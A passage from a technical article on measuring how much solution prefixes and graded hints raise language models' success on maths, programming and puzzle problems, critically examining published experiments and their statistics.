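| Has memorised the reference solution | High | High |

Likelihood scoring takes little enough compute that the experimenter can run it on every reference solution before sampling any rollouts. Sharp drops in probability are good places for extra cuts, and rollouts from just before and just after each drop can show whether it reflects a missing idea or only an unusual phrase.

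## Reading the shape of the success curve

A solver stuck on one rare step can have the same unaided success rate as a solver that is unreliable on every step, but their success curves look different. Measured curves are harder to interpret because noise, leaked answers and unfamiliar text can change their shape. In published experiments, success jumps at one point, rises early, goes up and down, or stays low throughout.

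### A sudden rise

On each of the five problems that Setlur and colleagues plotted, accuracy stays near zero until the supplied text reaches a key step, then jumps. They interpret the jump as the point where the text reveals a strategy the model was unlikely to choose on its own.

A jump does put an upper limit on that chance. If success rises from 2% just before a sentence to 60% just after it, the model writes that sentence, or an equally helpful one, in at most one in 30 attempts from that point. The true rate could be far lower.

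Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, found sharp rises in a larger sample than these five problems. They drew 128 responses to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 and kept the correct ones on problems that the model did not always solve. They then estimated the success rate at points along each response, using 128 rollouts per point. Depending on the model, 36% to 62% of these responses contained at least one sharp rise. Because the responses were all correct, the success rate had to rise somewhere, but the rise could have been gradual.

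A sharp rise can mark an idea, but it can also mark a hard calculation or a guess. In one response by Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate rises when the model works out that two unknowns must be equal, again when it finds the root of a cubic equation, and once more at an ordinary-looking calculation that is apparently hard for the model. In other responses, the rate stays near zero almost to the end and then rises sharply. Bachmann and colleagues read these responses and found that the model had nearly always guessed the answer. Such late rises occurred in 20% of the correct responses by Qwen2.5-1.5B and in none by Qwen3-32B. If a reference solution ends in a guess, the curve will jump where the guess appears.

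A curve can also look as if it jumps when no single step is hard. Suppose a solution has 100 steps, and the model gets each one right 90% of the time and never corrects a mistake:

| Share of the solution supplied | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.003% |
| 50% | 0.5% |
| 70% | 4% |
| 80% | 12% |
| 90% | 35% |

On an ordinary graph, this curve stays near zero for more than half its length and then climbs steeply, even though each extra tenth of the solution multiplies the success rate by only 2.9. Compounding at that rate can't produce a rise from 2% to 60% between neighbouring tenths, which is a factor of 30. On a logarithmic axis, the compounding curve becomes a straight line and a missing idea appears as a step. The Erdős lemma in the worked example by Setlur and colleagues looks like a step, since accuracy changes when the text reaches it.

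### Finding the exact token

In 2024, Abdin and colleagues automated the search for such points with pivotal token search. The method estimates the success rate at the start and the end of a solution. If the two differ by at least 0.2, it estimates the rate at the midpoint and repeats the comparison on each half, until only single tokens remain. For a solution of 1,024 tokens with one decisive token, this takes 12 estimates instead of 1,025. Abdin and colleagues used the results as training data, pairing a better and a worse token after the same prefix.

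The search can miss a fall that a later rise cancels. *Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee et al., 2026) shows a response by Qwen3-4B in which the success rate drops from 69% to 34% at one token and from 44% to 16% at another. The rate then recovers to 80% after the model writes "But wait" and corrects its arithmetic. A search that compared the 69% before the first drop with the 80% after the recovery would find a difference of only 11 points and stop.

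Ko and colleagues avoided this by measuring after every token. They took one response from each of seven models to each of 230 mathematics problems, whether or not it was correct, and ran 64 rollouts from every position. This used 4,047 hours on A100 graphics processors, or about two and a half hours per response. A token counts as a cliff if the success rate falls by more than

0.1 + 1.645 · √[p(1 − p)/64 + q(1 − q)/64],

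where p is the measured rate before the token and q the rate after it. The square root is the standard error of the difference. A measured fall from 50% to 30% doesn't qualify, because the threshold there is about 24 points.

To check that cliffs matter, researchers sampled new continuations from just before and just after the first cliff in incorrect responses. On GSM1K, a set of school-level word problems, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 60% of attempts from before the cliff and 23% from after it. Because these continuations were new, noise in the original measurements can't explain the gap.

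Some individual cliffs must still be noise. Ko and colleagues call a cliff deterministic if the model gave the token a probability of at least about 99%, and 47.9% of the cliffs for Qwen3-8B meet this definition. About 99% or more of the rollouts from just before such a token will produce it next, so the true success rates before and after it can differ by at most about one percentage point. A measured drop of 18 points or more at such a token is therefore noise, unless feeding the text back changed something.

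False alarms should be fairly common at this sample size. If the true success rate stays at 50%, about three tokens in every 1,000 will pass the threshold by chance. In Qwen3-8B's responses, 69.1% of tokens are deterministic in the same sense. If false alarms are equally likely at every token, about 69% of that model's cliffs are false alarms (47.9 divided by 69.1). The same rough calculation gives 33% for Llama-3.1-8B and 12% for Llama-3.2-1B. Training on deterministic cliffs also improved accuracy less than training on other cliffs, which fits this explanation.

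Anyone who finds a jump in a success curve can check it in two ways. They can sample a fresh batch on each side of the jump. They can also compute the probability q that the model would write the text in between, because the true rise can't exceed 1 − q.

### An early rise

If success is already high after a short prefix, the model seems to need help only with starting the solution. The same result can also come from problems the model could solve without a prefix.

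Hwang and Kim (2026), in *PS-PPO*, wanted to save computation in RL by training on only the first part of each solution, so they measured how early the outcome is settled. Two 7-billion-parameter models each wrote one solution to every problem in MATH-500, always choosing the likeliest next token. Hwang and Kim cut each solution at 50% and 75% of its length and sampled 32 continuations from each cut:

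| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with at least 80% success from the 50% cut | 73.4% | 74.2% |
| Problems with at least 80% success from the 75% cut | 82.2% | 84.4% |
| Correct solutions with less than 80% success from the 50% cut | 16.9% | 18.9% |
| Correct solutions with less than 80% success from the 75% cut | 7.1% | 8.6% |

The model wrote these prefixes itself, and nobody selected the problems for being too hard. In the paper's main comparison, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves 82.5% of MATH-500 without help. Its success rate on most of these problems was probably already high before the first token, so the high rate at the midpoint may not be an increase.

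Because the success rate is a martingale, its average can't rise over the course of a model's own solutions unless we select only the correct ones. This holds only approximately here, because the model always chose the most likely token instead of sampling randomly. The table therefore shows when the outcome of an ordinary solution becomes predictable. It isn't evidence that half a solution would let a model solve a problem it can't solve alone.

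An early rise on problems the model had failed would mean more. Bachmann and colleagues report that 20% of a stronger model's reasoning can be enough for a weaker model to solve problems it could not solve before. For example, Qwen3-0.6B improved significantly when it continued the reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with over 30 times as many parameters. They compare this to a person who finds a problem easy after learning one key identity.

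But even the first fifth of a reasoning trace can contain the answer. Li and Goyal gave their ten models prefixes of that length, and the guide had already derived the answer in 2.6% to 11.0% of them, depending on the model's problem set. An early rise on hard problems therefore needs the leakage checks as much as a late one does. It also needs a fresh batch of unaided attempts to show where the curve starts.

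### A curve that goes up and down

More of a correct solution sometimes seems to make a model less successful. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hint Tuning*, studied this while trying to shorten the output of reasoning models. Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote out its reasoning, and they split it into episodes wherever it contained a phrase like "wait", "hmm" or "on second thought". They then gave the first k episodes to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a related model that reasons more briefly, and checked its answer. (Fan and colleagues call this prefix a hint.)

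Fan and colleagues define the minimum effective hint, K*, as the smallest number of episodes with which the second model answers correctly. K* is 0 if the model needs no episodes, and the total number of episodes if it never answers correctly. Success at one episode guaranteed success at the next on only 25% to 32% of problems. They conclude that later episodes can distract the model, and that a few decisive episodes matter much more than the amount of text.

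This conclusion depends on how many attempts the model made at each cut. In the published procedure, it makes one. Fan and colleagues sampled eight responses per problem when they compared the lengths of the two models' solutions, but they don't say how many attempts per cut they used to calculate the figure of 25% to 32%.

With one attempt per cut, noise alone could produce a non-monotone curve, one that falls somewhere. Suppose the true success rate is 50% at each of ten cuts, so the extra text neither helps nor harms. There are 1,024 equally likely patterns of success and failure, and only 11 of them never go from success back to failure, so about 99% of the curves would be non-monotone. A true rate of 87% at all ten cuts would match the published figure, with 29% of problems showing continuous success. Many reasoning traces have more than ten episodes, which makes a chance fall even more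 likely.

K* also has the weakness of any rule that stops at the first success. Fan and colleagues report that 90% of the problems that need a hint succeed within the first 25 episodes, which they take as evidence that the critical steps come early. But if every attempt had a 9% chance of success, regardless of how many episodes the model sees, the search would still succeed within 25 episodes about 90% of the time.

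Larger samples reduce the problem but don't remove it. Bachmann and colleagues used 128 rollouts per point and counted a curve as monotone if it never fell by more than 10 percentage points between neighbouring points. By this rule, only 15% to 45% of correct responses were monotone, depending on the model. But at a true rate of 50%, the difference between two estimates has a standard error of 6 percentage points. If the true rate stayed at 50% along a curve with ten points, at least one fall of more than 10 percentage points would occur by chance over 40% of the time. Noise is much smaller when the true rate is near 0% or 100%, so it probably explains only part of the result.

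Some falls are certainly real. Bachmann and colleagues found tangents, where the model spends many lines on an approach that looks promising but leads nowhere, in 5% of the correct responses by Qwen2.5-1.5B and 41% of those by Qwen3-0.6B. If the prefix ends inside a tangent, the model has to correct the mistake before it can make progress. Ko and colleagues found cliffs in 358 responses, 32.4% of which still reached the correct answer. Even after discounting false alarms, a correct reference solution can easily contain a passage that makes success less likely.

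Bachmann and colleagues' figures only weakly support their suggestion that reasoning models are more erratic because they overthink. The two least monotone models, both at 15%, are Qwen3-0.6B, which is a reasoning model, and Llama-3.1-8B, which isn't. Qwen3-32B, also a reasoning model, reaches 36%.

They also tried to build solutions without tangents. At each stage, they sampled several possible next passages, estimated the success rate after each, and kept the best. Success rose much more steadily along these solutions. The rise is partly due to selection, since the procedure uses the correct answer to choose the text, but it suggests that a model doesn't need tangents to reach the answer. An experimenter who finds a dip can run a simpler test by deleting the abandoned approach from the reference solution. If the dip disappears and success from the later cuts stays the same, the deleted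 passage caused the dip. But if the dip disappears in a fresh batch of samples with the original text, it was noise.

### A curve that stays low

The main evidence for low curves is the guidability test by Li and Goyal, in which ten models solved far fewer of the shared mathematics problems, which all ten had failed, than of the problems they had each failed individually. Split by the share of the guide's reasoning supplied, the results for the weakest and one of the strongest models show how the two sets differ:

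| | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B, shared problems solved | 1.2% | 0.9% | 4.1% | 5.8% |
| R1-Qwen-32B, shared problems solved | 4.1% | 7.5% | 11.0% | 14.2% |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B, individual problems solved | 14.6% | 23.1% | 33.2% | 43.0% |
| R1-Qwen-32B, individual problems solved | 14.2% | 19.7% | 24.9% | 31.2% |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B, individual prefixes containing the answer | 7.7% | 17.2% | 31.3% | 46.2% |
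| R1-Qwen-32B, individual prefixes containing the answer | 3.8% | 6.1% | 12.4% | 22.6% |

Even on the shared problems, the curves aren't flat. R1-Qwen-32B's success rate more than triples between the shortest and the longest prefix. The 9.2% ceiling that Li and Goyal emphasise is an average over prefix lengths, so it doesn't show this increase.

The models also rank differently on the two sets. The small model scores higher on individual problems, averaging 28.4% against 22.5%, but much lower on the shared ones, at 3.0% against 9.2%. This is probably because a weak model fails many fairly easy problems. With QwQ-32B as the guide, the individual set contains 363 problems for R1-Qwen-1.5B and only 162 for R1-Qwen-32B. The small model's higher score mostly reflects an easier set, so we can't tell from individual sets which model makes better use of guidance. The shared set allows a fair comparison,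 but it consists of problems that even the strongest of the ten models rarely solved.

Leakage could account for the whole upward slope on the individual sets. R1-Qwen-32B's success rate rises by 17.0 points from the shortest prefix to the longest, while the share of prefixes that already contain the answer rises by 18.8. For the small model, success rises by 28.4 points and leakage by 38.5.

Leakage can't fully account for the starting level. At the 20% cut, R1-Qwen-32B solves 14.2% of its problems, but only 3.8% of the prefixes contain the answer, so at least 10.4 points come from prefixes without it. Some of those points may come from problems the model would have solved on a fresh attempt without help.

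For R1-Qwen-1.5B at the 80% cut, the success rate is lower than the share of prefixes that already contain the correct answer, so in at least 3.2% of cases the model had the correct answer in its own reasoning and still gave a wrong one. A curve that stays well below 100% once the prefix contains the answer is direct evidence that the model fails to use the prefix.

Li and Goyal ran a control to test whether models scored low because the guidance was not their own text. They gave the same kind of guidance on problems that a model had solved in all eight attempts, and all 15 models in the study stayed above 98%. Li and Goyal conclude that the low scores come from limits in the models' ability, not from differences between the guide's text and the tested model's.

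The control shows that beginning their reasoning with another model's words doesn't by itself make the models break down, although text about an unrelated question had often derailed them. But on an easy problem, a model can ignore the guidance and solve the problem its own way. High success there therefore doesn't show that the model can do what the hard problems require, which is to pick up an idea from another model's text that it would not have had itself.

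### The coding results and the forced answer

Guidance appeared to work much better for programming. Seven models solved 36% to 56% of the coding problems that they had each failed individually, and 21% to 47% of the shared ones. Li and Goyal suspected that the guidance already contained most of the answers, so they also forced an immediate answer after each prefix. These are the results on the individual sets for four of the seven models:

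| Model | 20% prefix, with reasoning | 20% prefix, forced | 80% prefix, with reasoning | 80% prefix, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.9% | 16.8% | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 29.4% | 10.4% | 70.2% | 66.6% |
| DeepMath-1.5B | 17.4% | 14.5% | 55.3% | 60.0% |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 19.6% | 18.0% | 60.8% | 66.0% |

Li and Goyal say that most of the guidance already contains the answers. This fits the results for the longest prefixes, after which the seven models passed the tests in 60% to 77% of forced attempts. But after the shortest prefixes, they passed in only 10% to 19%, and no model averaged as high as 50% across the four lengths.

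They also write that, when more guidance is given, forcing an answer works at least as well as further reasoning for most models. This is true of three of the seven models at the 80% cut and none at the 60% cut. For OpenThinker3-1.5B, further reasoning adds 19 points after the shortest prefix. The claim that models can't continue the guide's reasoning is therefore too strong for coding, at least for short prefixes.

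A correct forced program doesn't prove that the prefix contained the solution either, because the model may have written the code from a partial plan or from the problem alone. The published results start at 20%, so they don't include a baseline where the model is forced to write the program without guidance.

### Why one experiment finds jumps and another finds low averages

Setlur and colleagues saw accuracy jump when a prefix reached the key step, while Li and Goyal saw most problems remain unsolved with four-fifths of a solution supplied. Several differences between the experiments could explain this, but prefix placement and scoring probably don't, since both groups put the text at the start of the model's own output and scored the final answer. The tested models also overlap, since both groups used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the output of a stronger one.

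A more important difference is that Setlur and colleagues plot five problems separately, while Li and Goyal average over a whole set. If one shared problem in seven jumped to 100% and the others stayed at zero, the average would be 14%, which is what R1-Qwen-32B reached at the 80% cut. So the low averages could include jumps like those Setlur and colleagues found. Plotting Li and Goyal's results for each problem would settle this without new rollouts, if each problem already has enough.

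The source of the text probably also matters. Setlur and colleagues mostly used solutions that the tested model had found through long sampling, so the model had already managed every step at least once, in words it was likely to use. A solution by DeepSeek-R1 may depend on a calculation that a 1.5-billion-parameter model almost never gets right, in which case success could stay near zero even after the model receives the key idea.

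The source of the solutions affects which problems can be included. Long sampling leaves out problems the model never solves, while Li and Goyal could keep them because their solutions came from stronger models.

One experiment could separate these explanations. The experimenter would take problems from Li and Goyal's shared set and sample from a model such as R1-Llama-8B until it solves some of them. For each solved problem, the experimenter would plot one success curve using prefixes of the model's own solution and another using prefixes of the guide's, cutting each solution just before and just after the same idea. If both curves jump, the source of the text doesn't matter much, and the low averages come from the problems the model never solved. If only the curve from the model's own solution jumps, the model has trouble using the guide's text, or the guide's route requires steps that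 are harder for it.

Bachmann and colleagues and Li and Goyal seem to disagree more directly, since both gave weaker models the reasoning of stronger ones. This may be partly because Bachmann and colleagues emphasise the improvement over no help, while Li and Goyal emphasise how many problems remain unsolved. A rise in the success rate from 1% to 15% would fit both descriptions.

### Missing idea, weak execution or unfamiliar text

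No shape identifies its cause without a further check. These are the most useful pairings of a result, a provisional diagnosis and a check that could overturn it:

| Result | Provisional diagnosis | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Success is near zero, then rises by a large factor at one sentence | Missing idea | Force an answer right after the sentence, to see whether it gives the answer away |
| Success rises by a similar factor at every cut, on each problem separately | Weak execution | Measure how often the prefixes contain the answer |
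| Success stays low after the key idea, even in the model's own words | Weak execution of the remaining steps | Have a stronger model continue from the same cut, to see whether the prefix is a good one |
| Success is low after foreign text but high after the same steps in the model's own words | Poor use of foreign text | Check that the rewrite added nothing |
| Success is high from the first cut | The model could already solve the problem | Compare with fresh unaided rollouts |

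Poor use of foreign text is the only diagnosis that always requires a second curve, because the first curve will be low whether the model can't follow the guide's wording or can't carry out the remaining steps. More rollouts from the same prefixes will only measure that low rate more precisely.

A model can also fail a problem for more than one reason. Suppose success rises from 0% to 15% when the prefix reaches the geometric sequence in the circle problem, and from 15% to 90% when it reaches the limit of every term. The model doesn't think of the sequence on its own, and it is also unreliable at taking the limit. If RL made it propose the sequence every time, its success rate on the problem would still be about 15%.

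## Giving a hint instead of the start of a solution

A prefix that introduces the geometric sequence also fixes the notation and provides the first lines of the argument. If the model then succeeds, the reason may be either the idea or the written lines. A hint such as "try numbers of very different sizes" provides only the idea. The model still has to choose the sequence, take the limit and write the whole solution, so success after a hint is better evidence that it can carry out the solution.

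Hints go in the user's message, so they also work with closed models such as Claude, whose recent versions reject prefills. But a model can ignore or misread a hint. Hints also range from the name of a concept to a paraphrase of the solution, so the experimenter needs a scale for how much each one reveals.

### Grading the hints

Two 2026 papers offer such scales, and both use the hints in RL training. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses three levels. A model reads the problem and the reference solution, then writes all three hints, each building on the one before. Level 1 points to the key concept or approach, level 2 gives more direction on the method, and level 3 gives substantial guidance but leaves the student to finish. No hint may reveal the final answer.

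*Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) uses five levels of hint. At level 1, the hint-writer sees a failed attempt but not the reference solution. At level 2, it compares the attempt with the reference solution and names the concepts the attempt missed. Level 3 is a numbered strategy, level 4 adds intermediate calculations and specific values, and level 5 paraphrases the whole solution, including the answer.

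These are possible hints for the circle problem. They assume a failed attempt that made all the numbers equal, which gives a total of n/√(k + 1) instead of n − k.

| Scale and level | Hint |
|---|---|
| Three-level, 1 | Consider numbers of very different sizes. |
| Three-level, 2 | Try a sequence in which each number is a tiny fraction of the one before, and see what each term approaches. |
| Three-level, 3 | Take 1, x, x² and so on, and let x shrink. Find the limit of a term whose window doesn't wrap round, then of one whose window does, and count the terms of each kind. |
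| Five-level, 1 | You assumed that equal numbers give the largest total. Test this with some unequal numbers. |
| Five-level, 2 | Equal numbers don't give the largest total. What happens to a term when its number is much larger than the ones after it? |
| Five-level, 3 | (1) Choose numbers that shrink rapidly round the circle. (2) Find the limit of each term. (3) Treat the last few terms separately. (4) Add the limits. |
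| Five-level, 4 | Take 1, x, x² and so on. The first n − k terms each equal 1/√(1 + x² + … + x^(2k)) and approach 1. The last k terms approach 0. |
| Five-level, 5 | The full solution in other words, with the answer n − k. |

Level 1 of the five-level scale is a useful comparison because the hint's writer doesn't know the solution. If a model succeeds as often with that hint as with a numbered strategy, telling it that its first approach had failed was probably enough.

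The success rate at level 5, where the prompt contains the complete solution, is the highest one can expect. Agrawal and colleagues tested a model on hard problems from MATH, a standard set of competition problems, and included growing portions of the reference solution in the prompt. The success rate rose from 9.1% with no help to 79.0% with the complete solution, so about a fifth of rollouts still failed. For this model, a 60% success rate at level 4 would be about three-quarters of the maximum.

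### Why the levels are not equal steps

Liao and colleagues illustrate their levels with a contest problem that asks for the sum of all bases b above 9 for which 17 in base b divides 97 in base b. The level 1 hint is to rewrite both as ordinary integers, b + 7 and 9b + 7. The level 2 hint is to combine the two expressions so that b cancels. The level 3 hint includes the cancellation itself, which leaves only the condition that b + 7 divides 56, and an instruction to list the divisors.

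A level 1 hint adds little for any model that understands number bases, level 2 gives the decisive idea, and level 3 leaves only routine work. In a geometry problem, however, finding the right theorem may be the whole difficulty, and a level 1 hint would already name it. Needing a level 2 hint therefore means different things on different problems, so an average level over a set of problems means very little. The experimenter should report the success rate at each level instead.

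The length of a hint is no better a measure of how much it helps. Agrawal and colleagues give each hinted rollout an importance-sampling weight, which is its probability without the hint divided by its probability with it. They say that when a hint is light, the weight of a successful rollout stays close to 1, because the model has more or less solved the problem alone. But they prove that the average weight of successful hinted rollouts equals the unaided success rate divided by the hinted one. If a six-word hint raises the success rate from 0.1% to 50%, that average is 0.002, so the hint is not light by this measure even though it is short. The same is true of any hint that greatly raises a very low success rate.

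The value of the hint in bits, the measure that Pass proposed for prompts, is the base-2 logarithm of the success rate with the hint divided by the rate without it. The six-word hint is worth log₂(0.5/0.001), or about 9 bits. If the model never succeeded without the hint, the experimenter can still give a lower bound. After 512 straight failures, the unaided rate is probably below 0.6%, so a hint that raises success to 60% is worth at least 6.6 bits.

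### Poor hints and irrelevant ones

Hints at the same level can differ greatly in quality, and a detailed hint can be wrong. Agrawal and colleagues give an example of a large hint for proving that |a · b| ≤ ‖a‖‖b‖ for any two vectors. The hint is to start from ‖a − b‖² ≥ 0, deduce that a · b is at most half of ‖a‖² + ‖b‖², and then apply the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. That inequality only shows that ‖a‖‖b‖ is also at most the same quantity, so a model that followed the hint faithfully would write an invalid proof. The argument works if one first scales both vectors to length 1, a step the hint omits.

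Someone who can solve the problem should therefore check every hint before the experiment. As with prefixes, each level should have hints from several writers, to show how much wording matters.

The experimenter also needs to know what a hint does apart from its content. The words "here is a hint" may lead the model to treat the problem as hard and reason for longer. An irrelevant hint of equal length, introduced in the same words, controls for this. It can be general advice, such as checking small cases, or a true statement that barely helps. In the circle problem, for example, multiplying every number by the same constant leaves the total unchanged. A hint written for another problem is a worse control because it can distract the model, just as a prefix from another problem can. The effect of the content is the success rate with the real hint minus the rate with the irrelevant one.

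### Taking hints away from puzzles

In *PUZZLING-BENCH*, Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of hints by removing them. The benchmark contains 23,777 puzzles from Puzzling Stack Exchange, a website where people set each other riddles, ciphers and logic problems. A fifth of the puzzles come with hints from their authors. The researchers ran GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on a fixed sample of 255 puzzles, once as posted and once without hints. Only 40 of these had hints. The other 215 had the same prompt in both runs, so any change in their scores is noise.

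| Puzzles | GPT-6.1 Sol, hints shown | GPT-6.1 Sol, hints removed | Opus 5.5, hints shown | Opus 5.5, hints removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With hints | 55.3% | 44.7% | 50.0% | 35.0% |
| With two or more hints | 64.7% | 41.2% | 47.4% | 21.1% |
| Without hints | 78.5% | 79.9% | 69.2% | 68.7% |

Sharma and colleagues treat the change on the unhinted puzzles, at most 1.4 points, as the noise floor. But there were more than 200 unhinted puzzles, and a score on only 40 is noisier. On the unhinted puzzles, 9 to 13 verdicts changed in each direction, or roughly one puzzle in ten overall. At that rate, the score on 40 puzzles would have a standard deviation of about 5 points between runs. Without the hints, GPT-6.1 Sol lost 4 puzzles and Opus 5.5 lost 6, which is about two and three standard deviations respectively. The hints probably help, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

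Nearly all of the loss came from puzzles with two or more hints. On puzzles with a single hint, GPT-6.1 Sol solved just as many without it, and Opus 5.5 solved one fewer. This doesn't prove that one hint is useless. Puzzle authors may add more hints when nobody is solving their puzzle, so the number of hints could reflect how much the puzzle depends on them.

Unlike tests that keep only failed problems, this design doesn't select puzzles for low scores, so regression to the mean doesn't inflate the effect. But the design doesn't measure how many failed puzzles a model could solve with a hint, since the model may have failed some puzzles with the hint that it solved without one.

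### Tutoring a model through a programming problem

An earlier experiment used hints that responded to the model's mistakes. Shi, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Solve Olympiad Programming?*, collected 307 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad. GPT-4 solved 8.7% of them on a single attempt. They chose 15 problems, 13 of them from the easiest division, that neither GPT-4 nor GPT-3.5 had solved with any of the prompting methods tested. A person who had the solutions then tutored each model, and was supposed to give only general feedback, such as "you are using the wrong algorithm". The model had three attempts per problem, and in each attempt it could write up to five programs but run only one.

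Neither model solved any of the 15 problems without help, but with a hint GPT-4 solved 13 and GPT-3.5 still solved none. With only 15 problems, the 95% interval for GPT-4 runs from about 60% to 98%, and GPT-3.5's true rate could be as high as 18%, but the gap is still far too large to be chance. A hint test is meant to detect this kind of difference between models that score the same without help.

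The experiment can't show how much of GPT-4's success came from the content of the hints, because the tutor also told the model when a program was wrong. On a problem with three plausible approaches, being told "wrong" twice is enough to find the right one. In the earlier runs, GPT-4 could revise its programs after seeing results on sample tests, but nobody who knew the solution told it that its approach was wrong. A tutor who said only "that is wrong, try again" would have been a good control.

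Some of the feedback was also quite specific. On one problem, the tutor asked whether the model could use the cows' order to calculate the number of steps directly. GPT-4 then replaced its simulation with the counting method that solves the problem. A tutor who adapts to each model can address its particular mistakes, but two models never receive the same help, so written hints make the comparison fairer.

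### Supplying the whole idea

Programming contests usually publish an editorial for each problem, which explains the algorithm and why it works. Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026), in *Idea First, Code Later*, used editorials to separate finding an algorithm from implementing it. They had 19 models attempt 83 contest problems once in each of three conditions: given the problem alone, after writing their own editorial, and after reading an expert's editorial.

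The last column below divides the net gain from the expert's editorial by the share of problems that the model failed alone:

| Model | Problem alone | Own editorial | Expert's editorial | Gain as share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 68.7% | 83.1% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 45.8% | 72.3% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 19.3% | 48.2% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.9% | 45.8% | 43.4% | 20% |
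| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.8% | 6.0% | 8.4% | 4% |
| Average of all 19 | 23.2% | 23.1% | 37.7% | 19% |

Claude Sonnet 4 solved fewer problems than DeepSeek-R1 when working alone but more when given the expert's editorial, so its weakness was largely in finding the algorithm. Llama-3.3-70B gained almost nothing from the editorial, so it would probably fail most of these problems even if RL taught it to propose the right idea every time.

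The model's own editorial serves as a control, because it adds text and a planning stage but no outside information. On average it did not change scores, which suggests that the content of the expert's editorial explains the average gain. DeepSeek-R1's own editorials, however, raised its score by 17 points, slightly more than the expert's did, so planning before coding may account for its whole improvement. Writing an editorial lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score from 41.0% to 31.3%. Hadhoud and colleagues suggest that a flawed plan can commit a model to the wrong approach.

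The paper attributes every failure by a model that was given an expert's editorial to implementation. On the hardest third of the problems, the editorial raised average success only from 8.0% to 16.5%, and GPT-5, the best model, still failed 38% of them. But experts write editorials for other contestants and may leave out steps that those readers can fill in. A model that can't fill them in fails because it doesn't fully understand the algorithm, not because it can't write the code. Adding the missing steps would separate the two cases, because it should help a model that misunderstood the plan but make little difference to one that can't write the program.

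### Supplying the algorithm for a puzzle

When a task is long but simple, even a complete algorithm may not help. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable size. In one, the Towers of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain number of disks. When the researchers put the algorithm in the prompt, accuracy still fell to zero at about the same number. They concluded that the models have trouble both finding a strategy and carrying out a long series of logical steps.

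The hint probably gave the models no new information, since the algorithm appears in many textbooks. Most of the difficulty is in carrying out the algorithm, because N disks require at least 2^N − 1 moves. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time and never corrects a mistake would complete the puzzle 36% of the time with 10 disks and 2% with 12.

Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the full lists of moves ran into the models' output limits. He also pointed out that some instances of another puzzle, River Crossing, have no solution. When he asked for a short program that prints the moves for the Towers of Hanoi, models wrote it successfully. This shows they know the algorithm but doesn't test whether they can carry it out.

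*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, tested execution more directly by letting models produce the moves in stages. The models still failed at Tower of Hanoi with around eight disks, which takes 255 moves, so the output limit was not the only cause. The River Crossing failures did come from the unsolvable instances. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* later overcame the difficulty by splitting the task into single moves and choosing each one by a vote among several samples. The difficulty therefore lies in long, unchecked execution by one model, and a hint about strategy would not have removed it.

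### Counting help in capability evaluations

Evaluators of potentially dangerous capabilities also measure what a model can do with help, partly because a user with some expertise could give it the same help.

*Cybench* (2024), by Zhang, Perry and colleagues, contains 40 tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions. Each task has subtasks, which are questions about intermediate results. In the guided mode, the model works through these questions in order, so it knows what to look for but still has to find it. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks unguided and 17.5% guided, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.5% unguided and 15.0% guided. These are differences of two tasks and one task, so the guidance had no clear effect on either model.

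Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), by Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues, measures how much help a model needs to finish a task. When an agent gets stuck, a human expert helps, and the researchers count the information supplied in bits. For example, choosing one of eight actions the model has proposed supplies log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A low count means the model came close to succeeding alone.

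Converting this help into an unaided success rate is difficult. Højmark and colleagues, who also tested the milestone method, found that the estimates from expert choices were too low on every task they examined. An estimate can be too low if, for example, the model proposes eight actions at each of five points and four of the eight would work each time. Dividing by eight for every choice gives a success rate of 1 in 32,768, but the model would choose a workable action half the time, so its true rate is 1 in 32.

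The 2026 method of Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues starts the agent from prepared states rather than using an expert. This makes the help easier to reproduce, but the help is more like a prefix than a hint because the agent receives finished work instead of advice.

### When a hint and a prefix disagree

Comparing a hint with a prefix is meaningful only if both contain the same idea. A hint often summarises a whole solution, while a prefix stops partway through. For example, a numbered strategy for the circle problem mentions the terms at the end that need separate treatment, but the first fifth of a solution may not reach them. If the model succeeds only with the strategy, the reason may simply be that it received more information.

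If a hint and a prefix have the same content but the model succeeds only with the hint, this suggests that it can use the idea but has trouble with the supplied text. The prefix may be written in an unfamiliar style, take the place of the model's own restatement of the problem, or use notation that leads to harder algebra. Experimenters can test whether style is the problem by having the model reword the prefix. They can test whether the missing restatement is the problem by quoting the prefix in the user's message, which lets the model restate the problem itself.

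The opposite result, success after the prefix but not after the hint, has two likely causes. The model may be unable to turn advice into mathematics, or it may never have tried to follow the advice. A judge can distinguish these by counting the rollouts in which the model tries the idea. Suppose two models each succeed in 12% of rollouts after a hint to use rapidly shrinking numbers. One tries such a sequence in 15% of its rollouts and succeeds in 80% of those. The other tries one in 96% of its rollouts and succeeds in 12.5% of those. The first model needs a clearer hint, but the second already follows the hint and needs help with the limit.

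If both forms of help fail, the next thing to try is a more detailed hint. A model that still fails with the full solution in the prompt may be unable to follow it, or the verifier may be rejecting correct answers.

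## Training on prefixed problems as a check on the interpretation

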